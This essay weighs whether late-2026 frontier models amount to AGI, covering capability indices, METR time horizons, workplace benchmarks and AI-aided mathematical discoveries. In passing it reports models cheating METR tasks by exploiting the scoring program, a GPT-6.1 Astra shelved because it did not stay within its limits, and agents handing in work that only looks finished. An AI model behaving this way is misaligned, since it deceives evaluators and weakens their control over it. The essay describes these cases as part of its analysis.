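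| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Paying users |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | General release, after a preview for cyber defenders in late October |
| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Fast everyday model |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Low-priced frontier model |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Paying users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, and developers |
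| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Close to Carbon's quality, but faster |

The November dates come from TecAdmin (2026), a technical website that took them from the developers' own pages. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's last model of the month on the date given here, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) confirms the date for OpenAI. Fried notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google all updated their leading models in the first week of September, the week Astra came out.

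The main improvement in some of these launches was a lower price. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Google sells Neon as a faster and cheaper alternative to Carbon, and Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that independent testers found only a small gain in ability. A model that does the same work for less money is no closer to matching a human, though the lower price may change what businesses do with AI.

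Those testers work for Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On version 5.0 of the index, Google DeepMind listed Carbon at 59, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. A week later Google reported 61 for Neon, which put it third. Fable 5.2 led at its maximum effort setting, but thezvi reports that at the next setting down it tied with its rivals at 62.

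These scores can be compared only within one version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June, while its successor, Fable 5.1, scores 49 on version 5.0. The score is lower because Artificial Analysis changed the test, not because Anthropic's models became worse. Tracking progress over several years requires an index whose scores remain comparable when the test changes.

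### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this purpose. It gives each model one score, estimated from all the benchmarks the model has taken. The estimate assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's general capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would get half marks. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise with capability.

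For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the formula gives a score of 50% for a model with a capability of 150, about 88% for one with 160, and about 98% for one with 170. The benchmark is then nearly saturated, so going from 170 to 180 adds less than two percentage points, although the model has improved by as much as it did between 150 and 160.

Epoch collects results for many models and benchmarks and estimates together the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. The benchmarks have to overlap in the models they test. Suppose an old model and a middle one were tested on the same school mathematics benchmark, and the middle model and a new one were tested on the same research mathematics benchmark. Epoch can then compare the old model with the new one, even though no single benchmark could measure both. It gives a model a score only if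 it has at least four benchmark results for that model.

The formula would work equally well on any scale, so for convenience Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Scores have no maximum. A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though its practical effects may differ. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

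The ECI also has no reference point for human ability. It compares models only with one another, so a score of 167, unlike an IQ of 167, does not show how a model compares with people. An AGI would presumably score high, but no ECI score marks the threshold for AGI.

The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, such as scores inflated by training for the test. Developers may publish only their best results. Epoch reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report unfavorable results as well as favorable ones.

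### Seventeen leaders in 27 months

In Epoch AI's table of dated scores, 17 models took first place between 29 February 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, and 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. The median lead lasted 48 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for the shortest time, 16 days, and OpenAI's o1 for the longest, 104 days.

The competition was uneven, with OpenAI in front for 668 of the 831 days, or 80% of the time. Only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI overtook its own previous model. If a lead ends only when a rival company takes it, the median lead lasted 78 days.

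The scores are also too imprecise to show that every new leader was better than the last. Epoch gives Fable 5 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which it displaced, has 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These ranges overlap almost completely. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. A slightly different selection of benchmarks could have added some lead changes and removed others, but the overall rise from 126.5 to 162.5 is far too large to be measurement error.

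### What the trend predicted for Astra

Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line by about 14 points a year. Other estimates come closer to 15. At either rate, seven weeks bring about two points:

14 × 48 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.8, and 15 × 48 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.0

OpenAI released Astra 86 days after Fable 5, so the trend predicts a gain of 3.3 to 3.5 points. Epoch scored Astra at 167, a gain of 4.5 points, which is about one point more than predicted.

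Even that point may not be real. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's score can change without a retest. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, while the table used above has it at 153.1. That table ends before Astra, so Astra's score and Fable 5's come from different calculations. A shift of the same size could account for most of the surplus.

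The result also depends on where the line starts. Astra was 2.0 points above a line that starts from GPT-5 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro had been 1.8 points above the same line in April, so Astra's margin was not unusual.

The release of o1-mini was a real break in the trend. Before the reasoning models, the best score was rising by about six points a year. At that rate, it should have risen 1.4 points in the 84 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, but it rose 6.6, nearly five times as much. Astra's gain was only about 1.3 times what the trend predicted. Yet even o1-mini would fail most definitions of AGI by a wide margin.

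The lead changes also indicate roughly how surprising Astra's record was. Of the 16 leaders before Fable 5, 14 had lost first place within 86 days. If none of those models was AGI, the chance of a new record in that time without AGI is about 88%. Even if an AGI were certain to set a record, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.14, which would raise a 20% probability of AGI to about 22%.

### Can AGI arrive on schedule?

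Someone could object that this argument depends on AGI arriving with a jump. Water that warms by one degree a minute reaches its boiling point without any jump in temperature, and Astra could likewise have crossed the threshold while staying exactly on the trend.

This is true, but it makes the record even less useful as a sign of AGI. Suppose someone is sure that Fable 5 fell short of AGI and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 45 points of the index, a range invented for this example. Astra, which scored 4.5 points higher, would then have a one in ten chance of having crossed it. That chance depends only on the assumed position of the threshold and the size of the step, so it would be the same if OpenAI had released the model quietly. At 14 points a year, the best models would cover the whole range in a little over three years, so this person should expect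 AGI fairly soon but still think any particular release is unlikely to be the one that reaches it.

To use an ECI score to identify AGI, somebody would have to show independently which score corresponds to AGI. There may be no such score. A model can gain points in mathematics and coding while its long-term memory stays at zero, and another model that gained fewer points overall might have fixed that weakness.

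A better objection is that an average can hide a leap in one ability. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra's score on the Standard harness was eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that the new model scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated robot with two arms. Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6% ten weeks earlier, and GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. The ECI draws on several dozen benchmarks, so a single one has little influence on it. If robot control had been the last ability needed for general intelligence, the ECI would hardly have changed when a model gained it.

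So the steady trend cannot prove that nothing important happened. But a reader who looks only at the largest gain will see a breakthrough in almost every launch. Anthropic's table compares Fable 5.2 directly with Fable 5.1 on eleven benchmarks, and the gains range from 4.6 to 37.3 percentage points, with a median of 16.7. A leap would be good evidence if it gave the model an ability that earlier models lacked and ordinary people have, even if the model's ECI score did not change.

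### What fast progress shows

One could also object that, although no single release is a good sign of AGI, the speed of the whole series is. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 based on the earlier rate should probably now expect it sooner.

That is a good argument that AGI is near, but not that Astra or any other current model is AGI. The ECI measures only the speed of progress, and how much more is needed depends on which abilities are missing and how hard they are to add.

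The speed may also reflect what developers have been training their models to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests this is because laboratories have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) at work under such tight limits. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

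If Epoch's explanation is right, an optimist can argue that laboratories only need to work on the remaining gaps, and a pessimist can counter that the laboratories started with whatever was easiest to grade automatically, so progress on the rest may be slower.

One new model barely changes the estimated rate of progress. A straight line from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by 14.9 points a year, and extending it to Astra raises the slope to 15.4. That increase of half a point a year doesn't justify changing a forecast of AGI from ten years away to two.

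### If one model qualifies, its rivals probably do

The November models scored so closely that it is hard to see how one could be AGI and the others not. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are tied for first on the ECI, and the leading models are only a few points apart on the Artificial Analysis index. If the AGI threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in a 45-point range, the chance of it falling between two models one point apart would be about 2%.

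Different models also win different tests. Google's table for Carbon compares five models on 17 benchmarks, and Carbon leads on 14 of them. GPT-6 Astra scores highest on FrontierSWE 2, a coding test, Opus 5.5 on a test of computer use, and Google's own earlier model, Argon, on RiemannBench, a mathematics test. The table does not include Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released the day before Carbon became generally available. Anthropic's table includes both models, and Fable 5.2 beats Carbon on most of the tests for which both have scores, though not on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

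Anthropic and Google report different scores for the same models. Fable 5.1 scores 83.5% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.1 in Anthropic's table and 76.8% in Google's. On a test of scientific research, Anthropic reports 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Google reports 63.3%. Differences in test settings may well explain these gaps, but the gaps are larger than many of the leads either company reports.

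The parity argument has a sensible exception. If AGI requires good judgement about what a user wants, Fable 5.2 might qualify while GPT-6.2 Astra, which many users found worse at this, does not. But a supporter who claims that only Fable 5.2 qualifies has to base the claim on its judgement, because both models have high general scores.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also both fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Hong (2026) tested six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

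Naming the first AGI therefore looks rather arbitrary. Brockman thought it might be Astra, and ten weeks later Mollick called a model from a different company "almost" AGI. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.2 in August, the same debate could have started with Anthropic. Even within one company, the flagship may not stand out. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi found that Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

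A lead that kept growing would be more interesting, because some people expect an AGI to help its makers build the next model, which should let the company that had it first pull away from the others. AI may already be giving this kind of help on a small scale. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that AI was making Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast. But the leading companies were still close together in November, which is slight evidence against the idea that one of them had an AGI and the others had nothing like it. The evidence is only slight because a shortage of chips could hold the leader back, rivals could be getting similar help from their own models, and a company might keep its best system to itself.

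### Release dates and capability dates

Even if everyone agreed on the threshold, the order of releases would not show which laboratory crossed it first. A model leads for about seven weeks on average, but OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months, so a laboratory that waits that long and releases a capability second may well have had it first.

Google's year shows that public releases can be a misleading guide to a laboratory's progress. Its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 on the ECI in February, and the Flash models it released in May and July scored slightly less, which made it look as if Google had stopped making progress. The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026) describes how Google missed its own June deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro and how analysts began to doubt that it still had a frontier model. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded in July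 that Gemini 4 would be at the frontier when it was released. Argon followed at the end of September, and within six weeks Carbon was nine points above Argon on the Artificial Analysis index. Google's researchers had presumably made some of that progress before the autumn, while its public releases showed none.

Argon also has at least three possible release dates. Google gave it to a small group of cyber defenders on 30 September, Free Press Journal dates its introduction to 1 October, and TecAdmin lists 13 October, which is closer to when paying subscribers could use it. Carbon's dates matter more for the ranking, because whether it came out before Anthropic's Fable 5.2 depends on whether a preview counts. Google let cyber defenders use Carbon in late October, before Fable 5.2 was released, but most customers had to wait until the day after Fable 5.2's release.

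A released model can later become unavailable. Anthropic's page for the Fable series includes a notice that Fable 5 had become unavailable and a later one that access had been restored. A calendar that shows only the first launch omits the period when the model still existed but the public could not use it.

Some models are never released. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over safety concerns. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI did release smaller models under the 6.1 name, but its public flagship went from 6 to 6.2. If GPT-6.1 Astra had been the first system to meet somebody's definition of AGI, nobody outside OpenAI would have found out.

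The version that customers get may also be weaker than an earlier one. thezvi reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version. By then Anthropic had another model in internal use. Despite their different names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Fable 5.2 has stricter safeguards on what customers can do in biology and cybersecurity.

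Version numbers are not much more informative. TecAdmin lists 18 May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6.2 Astra, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.2 Astra replaced, more than three months after that date. Developers keep training models after the cutoff, so the date does not show when GPT-6.2 Astra acquired its abilities. But OpenAI may have done some of the work on it before the eleven weeks between the two launches.

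OpenAI's view is that some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so after bad reviews, but if it is right, some of the first reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra describe a version that customers never used.

Business also affects when labs release models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* points out that Fable 5.2 came shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. A company preparing to go public has a reason to release a strong model early, and its competitors have a reason to respond within days. Three flagship models in ten days are therefore not independent signs that AI reached a new level in the second week of November.

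Information from inside the laboratories would be more useful than launch dates. In early December thezvi reported that OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model has not yet had the further training that turns it into a product. OpenAI suggested that publishing these figures could help outsiders follow progress. They would show improvements before any launch, although better text prediction does not show that a model can do somebody's job. For the AGI question, it would be more useful if laboratories recorded the date each model first passed a fixed set of tests and let an outside evaluator confirm it.

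## Long tasks and paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which none of the results described so far directly tests. Employers pay people to finish jobs that take hours, days or months, and a model that answers hard questions in minutes may still fail partway through a longer job. METR therefore measures how long a task can be before models start to fail at it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

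A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure it used until autumn 2026:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
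2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For the rest, METR relies on estimates or on times from quality checks.
3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, then finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

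One can write the curve as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50% for any b.

A 16-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At a 50% horizon, the chance of success still varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who learned to recognize the tasks that GPT-5 always got right could safely delegate those, but running the agent again would not help with the ones it always failed.

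### Sixteen hours or three

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. These are two points on one curve, so they determine the rest of it. Taking 16 hours as exact, the formula gives these figures for higher success rates:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
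| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 95% | about half an hour |
| 99% | about 4 minutes |

The bottom rows are only extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the table shows how the same model can look ready to replace an engineer for two days or unfit to work unsupervised for half an hour, depending on the row.

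How much this matters for delegation depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a three-hour task takes 20 minutes to check, and a person redoes it whenever the model fails. With 80% success, the person spends 56 minutes on average, which saves more than two thirds of the time. For a 16-hour task that takes four hours to check, a 50% success rate brings the average to 12 hours, a saving of only a quarter. If checking takes eight hours, delegation saves nothing. (These checking times are invented, and the sums assume that the person catches every error.)

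Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher success rates. Individual releases can depart from that pattern. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% horizons of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. Their 80% horizons were 49 and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore more than doubled in three months, while the 80% horizon, the length of task a cautious employer might assign, grew by less than half. The margins of error are wide enough that some of this difference could be noise.

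### Why the scale ran out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used for Mythos Preview. Finding where a model's success rate drops to 50% requires enough tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. The confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Marcus rightly points out that the suite was still far from its limit at 80% success, so the three-hour figure for Mythos Preview is more informative than the 16-hour one.

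Cheating makes the problem worse. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and may rescore them. METR's June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours if cheating counted as failure to over 270 hours if it counted as success. Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of runs can move the estimate by days. Someone who wants to know what Sol is capable of might argue that it would have solved some of those tasks honestly. An employer should prefer to count cheating as failure, because a forged result is useless to the business.

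*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to around 50 hours in six months, so about 40 hours for Astra would fit the existing trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks and 16 hours was only a lower bound.

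The update also includes tasks that a program cannot grade. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are similar to the work of METR's own researchers, so a model with a one-week horizon in software still could not replace them.

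### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Even very long tasks can be clearly specified. In April, METR reported that agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rewriting a program of about 16,000 lines. A programmer who copies existing software knows what the finished product should do, but ordinary projects seldom come with so complete a specification.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences that METR had acknowledged. The original tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few penalize a mistake heavily or require careful use of a scarce resource. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong, since software engineers are knowledge workers and some of their work resembles these tasks. But extending the result to other jobs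 requires separate evidence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single length can describe how much paid work a model can do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to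 delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures like these to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He gets about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's benchmark from general capability scores would give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the best-known charts in AI are badly misleading about real work.

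Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the area might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor applied, OpenAI's 16 minutes would correspond to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, close to what METR measured for Mythos Preview. The models at OpenAI in October were newer and should have done better, but the remaining gap would be about threefold instead of 33-fold. The expert's time is still the right one for the charter's definition, because a system that outperforms people at their jobs has to outperform those who already know the job.

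### Direct comparisons with professionals

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to compare models with experienced workers. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) quotes one of its creators, Tejal Patwardhan, who calls it a key way to measure progress towards AGI. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. According to *GDPval* (2025), people in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, and a task takes an expert seven hours on average. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks. For each task, another expert compares the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

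In the first published results, on 220 of the tasks, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The figure for the older GPT-4o was about 12%. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines that result.

If ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. With ties on 20% of tasks, for instance, it would win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%. A score of 70.9% therefore means graders preferred the model's work more often than the professionals', unless they declared ties on more than about 42% of tasks. On this benchmark, AI was arguably already outperforming professionals nine months before Astra.

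That is impressive, but professionals do more than produce documents to order. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, criticized GDPval because each prompt contains all the information the model needs, whereas real employees spend much of their time finding it. Human graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Claude's win rate was 48% on PowerPoint files but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The difference suggests that some of Claude's wins came from attractive formatting, although the plain-text tasks may have been harder for other reasons. A win rate also counts a slightly clumsy report and one with a disastrous error as equal losses.

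SemiAnalysis released its own test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It puts models in simulated workplaces in eleven fields, usually for up to eight hours. In the finance example, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. The best model passed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

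GDPx and GDPval measure different things, so the drop from 70.9% to 12% does not mean that AI got worse. A model can write a better report than a professional and still fail a task with a strict pass mark. Safety filters also lowered some GDPx scores, and its designers chose fields where they expect AI to earn money early, which do not represent the whole economy. Testing human professionals under the same time limit would show how much of the difficulty is specific to AI. Still, the zeros in finance and law are hard to reconcile with the claim that models can already do most office jobs without help.

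Agents also struggle with simpler work. The ShellBench benchmark gives them personal errands in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts and outdated information. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, the agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school. Most employers would find such inconsistent work harder to accept than slow work.

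Cost matters too, since a business may not want an excellent worker who is too expensive. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person is better value above it. METR's test was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which it estimates that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six models, all older than Astra. The better agents made cheap gains at first but then had trouble finding more. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of human work, which would not cover a long research project.

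### What has changed inside companies

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who said that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the real effect is so large. The estimates may be too high partly because AI changes which tasks people take on. A programmer may build a dashboard ten times faster with AI, but if nobody would have built it otherwise, the company has gained much less than the speedup suggests.

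Some Anthropic employees gave even higher estimates, saying in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which reviewed the company's internal data from August to October, considered those answers very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at close to twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

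OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred working with the company's newest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. The poll resembles Ben Mann's hiring test, but it involved no payment, and the respondents work for the company that makes the model. They were also choosing a tool for themselves, so a researcher would still have directed and checked its work.

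AI has had smaller effects on finished products and profits than on individual activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

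### Slow organizations or missing abilities?

Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can blame companies for these disappointing results. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new autonomy record will not by itself persuade American businesses to hand over control. They have to give agents access to their systems, settle who pays for mistakes, and change procedures that assume a person does the work. McKinsey also published its survey before Astra came out, so its findings cannot count against Astra in particular.

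This explanation works well for most technologies but less well for AGI. A factory owner who bought electric motors had to rearrange the factory around them, because a motor cannot adapt to the factory. Companies hire people all the time without redesigning themselves, because a new employee adapts by asking questions, learning whom to trust and picking up the local procedures. A system as broadly capable as a person should be able to do much of this too. If a company first has to write down everything its staff know and divide every job into specified tasks, its employees are making up for abilities the system lacks.

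Employers could reasonably delay using even a true AGI. They know from long experience how people tend to go wrong, and they can check references and take a dishonest employee to court. They have no such experience with a new model, which may do excellent work in one area and be unreliable in another. A bank might therefore wait a year before letting an agent move money, even if it has judged the agent's abilities correctly.

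So slow economic effects are weak evidence soon after a release but become stronger with time. Suppose earnings would remain flat for the first three months with a probability of 0.9 if a model were AGI and 0.95 if it were not. Flat earnings would then lower a 20% belief in AGI only to about 19%. If they stayed flat for five years despite cheap and easy access, the probabilities might be 0.2 and 0.6, and belief would fall to about 8%. (All four probabilities are invented.)

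AI companies offer a better test because they have the fewest reasons to hesitate over adopting AI. OpenAI's researchers have early access, technical skill, generous computing budgets and a strong wish to automate their work. OpenAI counted tasks that they had already given to agents, so reluctance cannot explain why the agents failed to complete more than half of those lasting two to four hours. Faulty tools and vague instructions explain some failures, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also mentions weaknesses in judgement, planning and software quality, and work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. This is good evidence that agents still lacked important abilities in October 2026.

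Other companies could gather similar evidence by recording why people step in. The organization is the obstacle if staff mostly grant permissions or sign documents, and the model is the obstacle if they mostly fix bad work. Following firms that keep using the same model for two years would also help. If their gains kept growing, that would show the firms were still learning to use it, while gains that came only with each new model would suggest that the models' ability had been holding them back.

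New firms are also a useful test, since they have no old procedures to change. If AI could do most of an accountant's job, start-ups with hardly any accountants should be able to undercut established firms without making more errors. Freelance work would be an even quicker test, because one client can hire an AI agent without persuading a whole company to reorganize.

Researchers can measure AI's effect on people who keep their jobs by randomly assigning who may use AI on which task. METR did this with 16 experienced developers working on real issues, the kind of field experiment that AI Engineer describes. Larger trials could follow the work through to release and show whether extra code gets stuck waiting for human review or isn't worth releasing.

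### A result that would meet the charter's definition

To test whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, one could draw jobs at random from across the economy, in proportion to the wages they pay. The system would do each job for six months, alongside newly hired professionals with the same access, training and managers. It would have to find the relevant information, deal with colleagues and cope when priorities changed. Evaluators would subtract the cost of its mistakes, and of the time people spent correcting it, from the value of its work, and do the same for the professionals.

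The system would pass if it did better than professionals in jobs that account for more than half of all wages, with no more supervision than they had. In a random sample of 200 jobs, 130 wins would be convincing, because the margin of error on a 65% win rate is about seven percentage points. 103 wins would be inconclusive, because 51.5% is too close to half for a sample of that size.

The sample would have to include physical jobs, since the charter does not exclude them. If jobs that people can do entirely on a computer accounted for 40% of wages, a system could outperform people at every one of them and still fail. A developer could reasonably count only remote work, but that would be a narrower definition, and the developer should adopt it before seeing the results.

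Even a smaller trial could be informative. Mollick only demonstrated the newsletter business that Fable 5.2 designed. A trial could have an agent run a hundred similar businesses for a year, with 20 minutes of human help a month. If the agent earned more after all costs than experienced founders with the same starting money, that would be much better evidence of autonomy than a business plan, though only for one kind of work.

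Neither trial could give a result on release day. First place changes so often that the leading model at the start of a six-month trial would probably lose it long before the end.

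## New discoveries

A model that proves something nobody had proved before cannot have copied the answer from its training text. This makes discoveries seem like better evidence than benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training on similar questions. One discovery even contradicted an influential 1996 paper, which had declared a certain mathematical object impossible. Quanta Magazine reported in September that Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works for Anthropic, had shown with the help of AI that the object exists.

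But the training text may contain the methods even when it lacks the answer. A human may also have supplied the decisive idea, and outsiders hear mostly about the problems a laboratory solved. These doubts all apply to some degree to the most famous AI discovery so far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems for which the institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

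The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function also equals a product with one factor for each prime, so its zeros (the values of s at which it equals 0) contain information about how the primes are distributed. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. Below one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 130.

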